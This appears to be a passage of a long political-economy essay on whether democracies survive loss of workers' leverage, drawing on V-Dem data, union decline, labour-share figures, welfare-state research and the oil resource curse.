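These findings are compatible if wealth protects democracies from breakdown but not from erosion. A billionaire who barely feels a tax has little reason to finance a coup over it, but the tax does nothing to calm voters who think the system has cheated them. Rich, unequal democracies should then erode without breaking down, and the United States fits that description quite well on the 2025 figures.

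### The latest figures for the United States and Hungary

V-Dem rates liberal democracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Nord and colleagues report that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and that the country's world rank dropped from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone. They call the 2025 decline the largest one-year fall in the American record, which begins in 1789. The part of the score that measures how well Congress restrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the part for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. They now class the United States as an electoral democracy, after more than fifty years as a liberal one.

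The wider region also shows erosion without breakdown. Every country in Western Europe and North America is still a democracy, according to Nord and colleagues. But the share of the region's people living in a liberal democracy fell from 82 to 42 percent in one year, mostly because of the American reclassification.

V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 still reflects the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues therefore expected the November 2026 midterms to be decisive. The president's party lost the House and the Senate. Kenworthy (2026), in *The 2026 US Midterms*, reports an estimated turnout of 49 percent, the highest for a midterm since the 1940s.

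American democracy had survived by the test of whether incumbents can lose. McFaul's *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (2026) goes further and predicts that any more attempts by President Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail, which is a lot to conclude the day after an election. Okafor's *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* (2026) argues that democracy remains in trouble despite the result. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to October, lists only one of eight areas as stable, with five under pressure and two of serious concern. A new majority can restore congressional oversight fairly quickly, but it has less control over the courts and federal agencies.

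Hungary's April 2026 election was more lopsided. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives a record turnout of 79.56 percent. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, while Orbán's Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. In ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), international observers reported that voters had a genuine choice but that the ruling party had systematic advantages.

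Hungary's electoral system gave Tisza 71 percent of the seats for just over half of the votes, enough to change the constitution. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an account of the new government's first 100 days, describes how Tisza quickly began to reshape the presidency, the courts and the media, sometimes controversially. Tisza can use its majority to repair these institutions, but it could also bend them to its own advantage, much as Fidesz did.

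Hungary also affects the statistics, because its income per head is well above Argentina's in 1975. If Nord and colleagues were right to class it as an autocracy, it is, like Turkey, a rich democracy that broke down. Brownlee and Miao counted it as a survivor. The rule that rich democracies survive has so few possible exceptions that it depends noticeably on how one codes a single country. The election result supports Brownlee and Miao's coding, but not under the stricter test that also requires a level playing field.

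### The dispute over expert ratings

Much of this research relies on expert judgement. As Pew Research Center explains, V-Dem surveys scholars and country specialists, and Freedom House also bases its ratings on experts' views. If these experts read the same news and share the same worries, agreement between the ratings is weaker evidence than it looks.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts may have become gloomier about democracy even where little had changed. They looked at measures that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. But such measures can miss real erosion, because a government may take over television stations and intimidate judges for years before it wins an election it would otherwise have lost.

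This dispute affects some results more than others. In one of Rau and Stokes's models, the odds of erosion rise by about 20 percent each year, which they interpret as a sign that leaders learn from each other. Growing pessimism among experts could produce the same trend. It is less likely to explain the link between inequality and erosion, which remains when Rau and Stokes compare countries within the same year, because the experts would have to be especially harsh on unequal countries.

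### Rich countries have always needed their workers

Even with perfect measurements, this record would be hard to apply to an automated economy, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, and any of these differences could explain why their democracies survive.

Boix doubts that income is merely a proxy for the relative equality of the twentieth century, partly because growth has removed the kind of poverty that used to cause riots and coups. In 1850, about half of western Europeans were as poor as people in today's poorest African countries. Now over 90 percent of people in Europe and North America have at least as much as someone near the top of the income distribution had in the early nineteenth century. If this is why rich democracies survive, a rich automated country could be stable as long as its income reached everyone.

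The need for skilled workers is harder to rule out as an explanation. In Boix's history, the first factories needed many unskilled, poorly paid workers, and at most the well-off could vote. Democracy became secure in the rich countries only after mass production had raised demand for workers with more skills. The Gini coefficient for income also fell, from 50 or more in the late nineteenth century to about 30 in the mid-twentieth. Employers who needed a healthy, educated workforce also had a reason to accept the public spending that voters wanted.

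The simplest kind of determinism does not easily explain how early factory owners could depend on mass labour for decades without conceding mass suffrage. A determinist can answer that unskilled workers had little leverage despite their numbers because they were easy to replace. On that account, workers' leverage depends mainly on skill, and AI now threatens skilled work.

Two explanations can fit the same data perfectly and still disagree about a new case. Suppose that in every rich democracy income is $50,000 per head, most people do skilled work, and the yearly risk of breakdown is 0.1 percent. In every poor democracy income is $3,000 per head, few people do skilled work, and the risk is 3 percent. Income and skilled work can each fully explain this record. But for a democracy with an income of $200,000 per head and almost no workers, the income explanation implies a risk below 0.1 percent,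 while the skilled-work explanation implies a risk of 3 percent or more.

No study described here includes a country like that. Oil exporters come closest, since some are rich without much need for their citizens' work, but Przeworski and Limongi excluded them and Brownlee and Miao subtracted their oil income. A weaker comparison is possible within rich democracies, where incomes have kept rising while many workers have lost bargaining power.

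## Democracies in which unions and the labour share have declined

People who think democratic institutions can outlive their economic supports often point to the rich democracies since about 1980, which have kept holding elections while unions shrank and, at least in the United States, workers' share of national income fell. If citizens' leverage were all that sustained democracy, one might expect more of these countries to have stopped being democracies by now.

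### How far unions and pay have fallen

Union density is the percentage of employees who belong to a trade union. Across the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, average density fell from 30 percent in 1985 to 19 percent in 2005 and 15 percent in 2023/24, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. Nine in ten workers belong to a union in Iceland and more than six in ten in Sweden and Denmark, but fewer than one in ten in Estonia and Hungary. Density is also higher in the public sector, at 41 percent, than in the private sector, at 10 percent.

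The American decline began earlier and went further. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, put private-sector union density at roughly 35 percent in the mid-twentieth century and under 6 percent today. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 5.9 percent for 2025. By the Bureau's count, about half of American union members now work for government, 7.3 million compared with 7.4 million in the private sector.

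Working days lost to strikes have also fallen markedly since the 1990s, according to OECD figures cited by Ahlquist and Ntounias. They attribute this to less militant unions and tighter legal restrictions, and doubt that workers have simply become more satisfied.

The labour share is harder to track because there are several measures of it. The best-known American measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. In a 2013 paper, the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that this measure had fallen from about 64 to 58 percent over the previous quarter century, but that around a third of the fall came from how statisticians made that estimate. The real decline was therefore about four percentage points.

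That measure has since dropped much further. It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Another official measure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income. It peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and was 51.9 percent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure of 49.6 percent for the third quarter of 2026.

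| Measure | Who counts as a worker | 2000 | 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, nonfarm business | Employees and, by estimate, the self-employed | 63.9% (first quarter) | 52.8% (second quarter) | 11.1 points |
| Employee compensation, whole economy | Employees only | 56.6% (full year) | 49.6% (third quarter) | 7.0 points |

Mixing the two measures, by starting from 63.9 percent and ending at 49.6, gives a fall of more than 14 points, which neither measure supports. Comparisons with the distant past are also risky. Employee compensation was also below half of national income in 1929, at 49.5 percent, but far more Americans then worked for themselves, especially on farms, and this measure leaves out their earnings.

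A lower labour share also does not necessarily mean that workers have lost power. Elsby and colleagues found only weak evidence that the decline of unions had caused the fall they studied. They thought firms moving labour-intensive production abroad was a likelier cause. Such moves can reduce the power of the workers who remain, but they affect car workers far more than nurses.

### Unions and parties that threaten democracy

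Many union leaders and sympathetic writers think strong unions still protect democracy. Social Europe's *Democracy Under Siege*, for example, presents unions as defenders of democratic institutions against the far right. Ahlquist and Ntounias tested this claim and were sceptical of it.

One classification divides union power into four kinds. Structural power is the ability to disrupt production, which is greatest at ports and other places where the effects of a stoppage spread quickly. Associational power comes from members, money and organisation. Institutional power consists of legal privileges, such as seats on company boards or a role in running unemployment insurance. Societal power comes from public trust and from ties with churches, parties and other groups.

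Ahlquist and Ntounias argue that unions' structural and associational power has declined almost everywhere, and that their societal power probably has too, though it is hard to measure. Many unions therefore depend on legal privileges they won when they were stronger. A hostile government can revoke these privileges, so union leaders have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Unions might protect democracy by making voters less likely to elect anti-democratic politicians. For instance, they can raise low wages and so reduce inequality, which Rau and Stokes found predicts democratic erosion. Ahlquist and Ntounias compared union strength with the vote for anti-establishment parties in the most recent parliamentary elections in 34 European countries. They found almost no correlation, whether they measured strength by membership or by the percentage of workers covered by union contracts.

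An anti-establishment party isn't necessarily anti-democratic, and the list Ahlquist and Ntounias used left out Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice, presumably because both had been in government. Adding them made no difference. They also tried five other ways of identifying dangerous parties, and in some of these comparisons the parties did better where unions had more members. The data cover only 34 countries, and strongly unionised countries differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how Swedes would vote if Sweden had no unions.

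Surveys of individual voters support the same conclusion. In the 2024 American presidential election, about 43 percent of union members who chose a major-party candidate voted for Donald Trump, up from 34 percent in 2020. Among voters without a college degree, he won 55 percent of union members and 54 percent of non-members. In Germany's 2025 election, blue-collar union members voted for the far-right AfD at a higher rate than other blue-collar workers, although union leaders had campaigned against the party.

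One reason may be that unions have less contact with their members. In a survey of American union members during the 2024 campaign, 56 percent said their union had made no attempt to mobilise them politically, and only 15 percent attended a union social event at least once a month. Union density in the state that tipped the Electoral College also fell, from nearly 15 percent in 2000 to under 8 percent in 2024.

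Unions also register voters, fund campaigns and influence party programmes, so comparing members with non-members can miss part of their effect. In a 2018 study, James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties across state borders where only one state had passed a “right-to-work” law, which weakens unions' finances. These laws reduced the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points. Weaker unions therefore probably changed who won some elections, even if belonging to a union no longer changes how a typical worker votes.

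### Unions during democratic erosion

Voting patterns provide little evidence of what workers could withhold. Ahlquist and Ntounias therefore also asked whether unions resisted once an elected government began to undermine democracy. They examined eleven episodes since 2000, in Greece, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, Poland, the United States, Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, India and Turkey. For each country and year, V-Dem asks its experts which groups keep the regime in power and which are actively working to remove it.

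In each of the eleven episodes, no more than half of the experts named unions as an important source of opposition. In Hungary and India, few experts mentioned unions. In Poland and Mexico, a majority named them as supporters of the government that was eroding democracy. Poland's Solidarity, the union that had helped bring down communism, became an important ally of Law and Justice. *Labor Unions and Democratic Survival* (Ahlquist and Ntounias 2026) extended the survey to sixteen countries and reached the same conclusion.

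The expert ratings are rather imprecise. The median number of experts per country and year was ten, and the answer available to them covered the urban working classes as a whole, including unions. Their answers also changed with the party in office. American experts became much more likely to list unions as supporters of the regime when Joe Biden replaced Trump, so they seem to have been judging the government of the day rather than the regime. Ahlquist and Ntounias accept that things might have been worse without the unions.

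A determinist could say that unions failed because they were weak, as the theory predicts. Germany between the wars is a good example. In 1920 its main union federation organised a general strike that defeated a coup against the Weimar Republic. By 1933, after years of mass unemployment, the federation was much weaker. It declared itself neutral and marched in the Nazis' May Day parade. The next day, Nazi stormtroopers occupied its offices and arrested its leaders.

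But unions played little part in removing several of the recent governments. Law and Justice lost the 2023 election even though experts counted unions among its supporters, and Orbán lost in 2026 in a country where about 7 percent of workers belong to a union. These defeats at the polls are what institutionalists would expect. Poland and Hungary still depended on their citizens' work, however, so the elections don't show that voters could have removed these governments without that leverage.

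### Two strikes in defence of democracy

Organised workers intervened successfully in Israel in 2023, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government was trying to weaken the courts. In March, Netanyahu announced the dismissal of his defence minister, who had called for a halt to the legislation. Huge protests followed, and the Histadrut, the main union federation, called a general strike. The government paused the legislation after ten hours, according to *Israel* (2023), a report by Education International, a federation of teachers' unions.

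The Histadrut had been a reluctant opponent. The Morning Star reported that the union federation's chairman declined to take a stand against the whole plan "because there are many workers with different opinions." Employers supported the strike and, according to Ahlquist and Ntounias, demanded that the unions join. This made it quite different from a strike that workers impose on owners. In an automated economy, owners who opposed an attack on the courts could still shut down their own machines, but workers could add little to the shutdown.

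In *Workers for democracy*, Bondy (2025) compares Israel with Poland and is more hopeful about unions than Ahlquist and Ntounias are. Bondy argues that even much weakened unions can be pivotal in defending democracy, but now depend on coalitions with other groups. These coalitions can make a mobilisation possible, as in Israel, or keep unions out of a political fight. The Israeli strike only paused the plan. Parliament passed one part of it that July, and the Supreme Court struck that part down the following January.

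South Korea is the clearest recent case of unions acting quickly and on their own initiative. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Within hours, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions worked with parties and civic groups to call a general strike. Ahlquist and Ntounias credit the confederation with helping to defeat Yoon's attempt to impose martial law. They note that union membership in South Korea is not especially high, but that the confederation has deep roots in important industries, depends little on the state and has living memories of the struggle for democracy in the 1980s.

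It is hard to say how much the strike mattered. Parliament voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it, before a stoppage could have done any economic damage, and Yoon gave way before dawn. Soldiers had entered the parliament building but did not stop the vote. Martial law failed that night mainly because of the lawmakers, the crowds and the soldiers' half-heartedness. The threat of a strike may have made Yoon's position look more hopeless and added to the pressure for his impeachment eleven days later.

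Ahlquist and Ntounias suggest that unions may respond better to sudden, obvious attacks on democracy than to gradual erosion. Weingast's coordination model implies much the same, because martial law is easy to recognise as a violation. Unions could therefore still help resist coups but do little to stop gradual erosion, which is the threat rich countries now mostly face.

### Welfare states without strong unions

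The welfare state is another test of how closely policy follows leverage, because unions and labour parties fought for much of it. Pierson argued in his 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* that it largely survived Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, although both wanted to cut social spending and faced weakening unions. In a 1996 article he added Germany and Sweden and again found that the main programmes had been hard to remove.

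His explanation was that these programmes had created groups of beneficiaries who would defend them. Suppose a government takes 1,000 dollars a year from each of a million pensioners and returns the savings to 50 million taxpayers. Each taxpayer gains only 20 dollars, which most will hardly notice, but the pensioners will remember the cut at the next election. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy, the same kind of arithmetic helps a small group of landowners defeat their workers, whereas here it helps people who depend on public money.

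In 1981, Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 against penalising them. Determinists have trouble explaining pensioners' influence. Pensioners don't strike, few could fight, and they generally pay less tax than workers, but politicians fear them because they vote in large numbers. This is some of the best evidence that the vote can give people influence even when they have no economic leverage of their own.

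Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme disputed Pierson's account in a 2003 article on 18 rich countries between 1975 and 1995. For sickness, work-accident and unemployment insurance, they measured how much of a worker's previous after-tax income each benefit replaced. By this measure, several countries, including Britain, had made large cuts. Major cuts, defined as falls of at least ten percentage points, were less likely when left-wing parties were in government. Class politics therefore still affected welfare policy after the period in which welfare states were growing.

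Total spending can rise despite such cuts. Suppose 5 percent of workers are unemployed and each receives a benefit worth 60 percent of the average wage. If unemployment doubles to 10 percent and the government cuts the benefit to 40 percent, total spending rises by a third, although each unemployed person receives a third less. Korpi and Palme also counted the return of mass unemployment as a defeat for workers in itself, because full employment had been one of the gains workers won after the Second World War.

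The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different benefits. Nearly everyone expects to draw a pension, so pensions have very broad support. Few people are unemployed in a normal year, and most of them hope to find work soon, so unemployment benefits depend more on unions and left-wing parties for support. If automation left most adults dependent on public payments, those payments might gain the broad support that pensions have now. But today's pensioners are a minority supported by workers, many of whom are their children, whereas the taxpayers in an automated economy might be a handful of companies.

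### Whether policy still follows ordinary voters

Even if elections and welfare programmes survive, citizens may be losing influence over everything else. In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002, using survey data on what middle-income and affluent people wanted. After controlling for the preferences of the affluent and of organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on whether a proposal became policy.

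Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in 2017 and found that the majority of the middle class disagreed with the majority of the rich on only 185 of the proposals, about a tenth. On those, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

The studies are compatible, because people can get what they want without having any influence. If the rich and the middle class agree on 900 of 1,000 proposals and get their way on 60 percent of those, each group gets what it wants 540 times. If the rich also win 53 of the other 100, their total is 593, against 587 for the middle class. The middle class would do nearly as well as the rich even if politicians listened only to the rich on the 900 shared preferences. If automation gave owners and everyone else much more to disagree about, that agreement would no longer protect ordinary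 voters.

The affluent in these data are also not very rich. Gilens and Page used the opinions of people at the 90th percentile of income, a group that includes many doctors and senior engineers. These people live mainly from their work. The surveys contain too few billionaires to study separately, so the data can't show how much influence the owners of very large companies have.

Research on other countries has found smaller gaps in influence between rich and poor than the most pessimistic readings of Gilens and Page suggest. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared public opinion with policy across many countries in a 2024 article titled *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*. Unions appear to narrow the gap. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller reported in 2021 that members of the US House of Representatives responded more to poorer constituents in districts where unions had more members. That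 supports the moderate determinist view, since weaker organisation seems to reduce citizens' influence long before it deprives them of elections.

A majority can win part of what it wants, as happened recently in Missouri. In November 2024, about 58 percent of voters there approved a higher minimum wage and a right to paid sick leave. Business groups opposed the measure, and in 2025 the state legislature repealed the sick leave but let the minimum wage rise to 15 dollars as planned. Voters could still punish the legislators at a later election, if enough of them cared more about sick leave than about other issues.

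### How much the record can test

Union density is a poor measure of how much leverage workers have lost. A restaurant can't open without cooks, even if they have no union. In American leisure and hospitality, only 3 percent of workers belong to a union, but wages rose faster than in most other industries when staff were scarce after the pandemic. Workers got these raises by quitting or by being hard to replace, without collective organisation.

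People can also strike without much legal protection. West Virginia's teachers had no right to bargain collectively, and strikes by public employees were unlawful there. They walked out anyway in 2018, closed schools in every county for nearly two weeks and won a 5 percent raise. The decline of unions had made it harder to get people to join (*p* in the earlier condition for a successful strike, *p* × *s* > *c*), but the damage they could do together (*s*) had hardly changed.

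The fall in the labour share is also modest compared with the near-total loss that full automation could cause. Employee compensation fell from 58.4 percent of national income in 1970 to 49.6 percent in late 2026, about 15 percent below its peak. A firm that pays out half of its income in wages may also depend on its workers just as much as when it paid out three fifths, because it would still have to close if they all walked out.

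The number of countries and years is also small. If twenty rich democracies with strong unions each had a 0.1 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, the chance of no breakdown over forty years would be 45 percent. If the decline of unions had doubled the risk from the start, that chance would still be 20 percent, so the absence of breakdowns could hardly rule out a doubling. If the decline had raised the risk tenfold, the chance would be only about 0.03 percent. The survival of these democracies is therefore good evidence that weaker unions aren't quickly fatal to democracy, but it does little to show that they are harmless.

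The decline of unions might also take decades to harm democracy. American private-sector unions were strongest around 1950, and the sharpest fall in the country's democracy rating came in 2025. Cornell and Barenberg (2022), in *Labor's Obstacles and Democracy's Demise*, ask whether weaker unions left a void that authoritarian politics has filled. Ahlquist and Ntounias note that unions declined and democracy eroded at the same time in several rich countries, but take no position on whether one caused the other. Many other changes over those 75 years, including those in television and immigration, could also have caused the fall in the American rating.

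If democracy eroded a fixed time after unions declined, countries whose unions collapsed early should be among the first affected. But in New Zealand, the share of workers covered by union agreements dropped steeply after reforms in the 1980s and 1990s, and more than thirty years later the country is still one of the world's most highly rated democracies. A determinist can reply that other supports for democracy made up for the loss. That is plausible, but it leaves the theory with little basis for predicting when erosion should happen.

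Union rights show that institutions can long outlast the strength that created them. Across the OECD, union density halved between 1985 and 2023/24, but the share of workers covered by collective agreements fell by less than a third, from 47 to 34 percent. Many countries apply these agreements to workers who never joined a union. In Germany, fewer than half of employees are now formally covered, but collective agreements still directly or indirectly affect three in four (Schnabel 2025, *Unions and employers' associations in Germany*).

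High union membership also depends largely on rules made when unions were stronger. In every country with union density near or above 50 percent except Norway, union-linked funds help run unemployment insurance, which gives workers a reason to join even if they never expect to strike. But private insurance funds have begun to attract workers who want the insurance without the union, and density has fallen as a result.

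Governments can also remove such rights much faster. In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to ignore union contracts and bargaining rights covering nearly a million workers, according to Jacobin's *US Union Membership Actually Held Steady in 2025* (2026). Union density among federal employees still rose over the year, from 29.9 to 31.1 percent, according to EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*. CEPR's *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025* found a drop in the last quarter, though from a small sample. The government still needs most of these workers, and it would have even less reason to respect the contracts of workers whom software could replace.

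## States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes

Unlike rich democracies, which have always needed their taxpayers, some oil-exporting governments have hardly needed theirs. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner trace the study of these governments to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He described "rentier states," which receive large payments from abroad, above all for oil. Such a state can grow without taxing its citizens, which Mahdavy thought made it easier for the government to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation," reversing the American colonists' slogan.

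Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government no longer depends on its citizens for money. The claim that oil harms democracy is called the political resource curse.

### How oil money could weaken citizens

*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark 2014) distinguishes two mechanisms. One is that oil revenue removes the need for the bargaining over taxes that Bates and Lien thought produced early parliaments. Suppose a government raises 100 a year in taxes, angry taxpayers could hide enough income to cost it 30, and sharing power would cost it 20. The government does better to share power. If oil then pays for 80 of the 100, the same rate of evasion costs only 6, which is less than the 20 lost by sharing power, so the government has no financial reason to share it. Low taxes and generous public spending also leave people with less to complain about.

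Oil revenue also pays for patronage and repression. A ruler who controls the money can give jobs and contracts to possible opponents, or spend it on police and soldiers. This would strengthen the ruler even if citizens still paid taxes.

Some direct evidence supports the tax mechanism. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a field experiment by Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. A treatment about taxation led villagers to monitor public officials more, while one about windfall revenue did not. McGuirk used surveys from 15 African countries and found that when resource income rose, people saw less tax enforcement and demanded less democracy. Statistical support from comparisons between countries is more fragile, perhaps because governments often conceal their oil income.

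### Different effects on dictatorships and democracies

Wiens and colleagues asked whether resource income affects dictatorships and democracies differently. Their data cover 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, with 121 changes from autocracy to democracy and 72 in the other direction. They estimated a country's chance of being a democracy in a given year from its regime the year before and its resource dependence, controlling for income, economic growth and civil war. They measured dependence as income from oil, gas, coal and metals divided by GDP. The share of government revenue that came from resources would have been a better measure, but those figures existed for only nineteen countries.

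Wiens and colleagues allowed the effect of resource dependence to differ between autocracies and democracies. If oil kept dictators in power but did nothing to democracies, a single estimate for all countries would be an average that fit neither group. Their model therefore includes an interaction term, a number added to the effect only for countries that were democracies the year before. The estimated effect is −5.13 for autocracies and −5.13 + 4.88, or −0.25, for democracies, which is close to zero.

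These numbers are changes in the log odds. If an autocracy's resource income rises by ten percentage points of GDP, its odds of being a democracy the next year are multiplied by e^−0.513, or about 0.6, so a 5 percent chance becomes about 3 percent. In a democracy, the same rise would reduce a 99 percent chance of remaining one to 98.97 percent.

Wiens and colleagues also calculated what would happen to two kinds of autocracy, each starting with a 5 percent chance of being democratic. One resembles Egypt, where resources supply about 4 percent of GDP, and the other Saudi Arabia, where they supply about 35 percent. The increases in the table are relative to these levels, so a 10 percent increase raises the Saudi share from 35 to 38.5 percent of GDP.

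| Increase in resource dependence | Chance of democracy, country like Egypt | Chance of democracy, country like Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One-time increase of 10%, a year later | 4.85% | 4.4% |
| One-time doubling, a year later | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| One-time doubling, ten years later | about 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Permanent increase of 25%, ten years later | 3.4% | 0.7% |

(The article gives 1.9 percent for Saudi Arabia after a doubling, but the 72 percent reduction it reports implies 1.4.) The permanent increases matter most, because their effect builds up from year to year.

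For democracies, the estimated effects were tiny and statistically insignificant, however large the increase. Wiens and colleagues conclude that the resource curse is about "autocratic persistence, not the origins of autocracy." On this reading, oil revenue keeps democracy from emerging but does not bring down existing democracies.

The finding about democracies rests on much weaker evidence than the finding about dictatorships. Only 72 democracies broke down in nearly two centuries, and most of them had little resource income. The published standard errors imply a 95 percent range of about −2.9 to 2.4 for the effect on democracies, assuming that the estimates for democracies and autocracies are roughly independent. A ten-point rise in dependence could therefore do anything from increasing the odds of breakdown by a third to reducing them by a fifth. A thirty-point rise could do anything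 from more than doubling the odds to halving them.

Hardly any democracy has been that dependent, either. The democracy with the highest average in these data is Norway, at 7.3 percent of GDP, so, as Wiens and colleagues acknowledge, their estimates for highly dependent democracies apply to no actual country. (The ranking presumably leaves out countries that were dictatorships for part of the period, such as Venezuela, where oil has been far more important to the economy.)

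### The dispute over dictatorships

In 2001, Michael Ross extended a theory about the Middle East to the rest of the world. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with larger oil exports relative to GDP were less democratic. In his account, rising incomes normally favoured democracy, but much less so when the income came from oil.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A country might be a dictatorship for reasons that go back centuries, and the same reasons might have kept it from developing any industry except oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from 1800 onward. They found no link between increases in resource reliance and authoritarianism, and the results of many of their models even suggested that resources helped democracy. Of the 53 resource-reliant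 countries they plotted individually, only eight showed the pattern that the resource curse predicts, while 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that a country's own past is the wrong comparison when democracy is spreading everywhere. Suppose that over thirty years the average democracy score of oil states rises from 20 to 35 out of 100, while the average for similar countries without oil rises from 20 to 60. The oil states look unharmed compared only with their past, but they have fallen 25 points behind the others.

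They also argued that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil. No country produced more than 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

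Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's own model, letting the effect of oil change around 1980, and found that oil had a harmful effect on democracy after that date. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers.

This is a good answer to the claim that there is no resource curse, but it doesn't settle how large the curse is. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, a large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross also could not prove that nationalisation caused the change, because they lacked reliable data on nationalisation.

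Countries have tended to become more democratic after their oil production declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic than before. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests for democracy and competition in elections increased.

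Scores had not been rising relative to the trend before production peaked, which makes it less likely that democratisation was already under way for some other reason. The result fits moderate determinism well, since citizens gained influence as their government lost the income that had made it independent of them. But the rise occurred mainly in countries whose production peaked after 1980, and even after the peak, oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

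### The dispute over democracies

Researchers agree less about whether oil harms existing democracies. Ross sorts the studies into three groups. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable or more democratic, and others, including one by Wiens and colleagues, find no stabilising effect. A smaller group, which includes Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, finds that oil may stabilise rich democracies with strong institutions but weaken poor ones.

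Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon also found harm to democracy in a study of 46 African countries. Resource dependence made little visible difference before 1990, when nearly all the countries were dictatorships. After the democratic reforms that followed, the more dependent countries were more likely to slide back toward dictatorship between 1994 and 1998. These democracies were only a few years old, so the result is weak evidence of how an old democracy would cope.

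Oil revenue might help a democracy survive by letting it tax the rich less. In the earlier coup example, an elite loses 24 percent of its income to a 30 percent tax, so it gains from a coup that destroys 20 percent. If oil revenue paid for half of the transfers and the tax fell to 15 percent, the elite would lose only 12 percent, and a coup would leave it worse off. Thad Dunning argues that oil has helped democracy in unequal countries, especially in Latin America, by making the rich less afraid of redistribution. Kevin Morrison found that democracies with more non-tax revenue tax their elites less. However, whoever seizes the government also gets the oil, and the example leaves out this incentive for a coup.

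Oil can also weaken political competition without ending democracy. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states back to the late 1920s and found that those with more oil and coal income had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. This happened even though private companies owned the oil and coal, so the income did not go directly to the state. Studies of local government in Argentina, Brazil and India also found that windfalls kept incumbents in office longer. In parts of India, higher mineral prices led to more victories by candidates with criminal records.

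A study that counts only democratic breakdowns would miss all of this, but voters in these places may not have lost control. They might have re-elected politicians because they liked the lower taxes.

### What the studies measure

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a political change. Wiens and colleagues count a change only when a country crosses the line between dictatorship and democracy. Some other researchers count any movement of three points on a 21-point scale within three years. By that definition, the same countries had 3,537 upward changes and 633 downward ones, compared with 121 and 72 by Wiens and colleagues' definition. A dictatorship that allows a slightly freer press for a few years can therefore affect one study's results and not another's.

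Researchers also disagree about how to measure oil wealth. Suppose two countries each produce oil worth 1,000 dollars per person, but total income per person is 5,000 dollars in one and 50,000 in the other. They are equally abundant in oil, but the poorer one is ten times as dependent on it, at 20 percent of income instead of 2. Measures of dependence can therefore make oil look harmful to democracy because poor countries are less often democratic. Wiens and colleagues try to correct for this by including income in their model, but they still prefer dependence because a ruler's need to bargain with taxpayers depends on what other money is available.

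Oil can make a country richer, and richer democracies are more likely to survive. A model that holds income constant removes this benefit and may exaggerate oil's total harm to democracy. The harm reported in *The Oil Curse* and similar work also appears only in data from recent decades.

Comparing each country only with itself over time is another way to control for differences between countries. But when the outcome is simply democracy or dictatorship, a country that never changed regime provides no information. In Wiens and colleagues' data, the method would exclude 58 countries that were always autocracies and 25 that were always democracies, half of the total. The excluded autocracies would include Saudi Arabia, the kind of country the theory is about.

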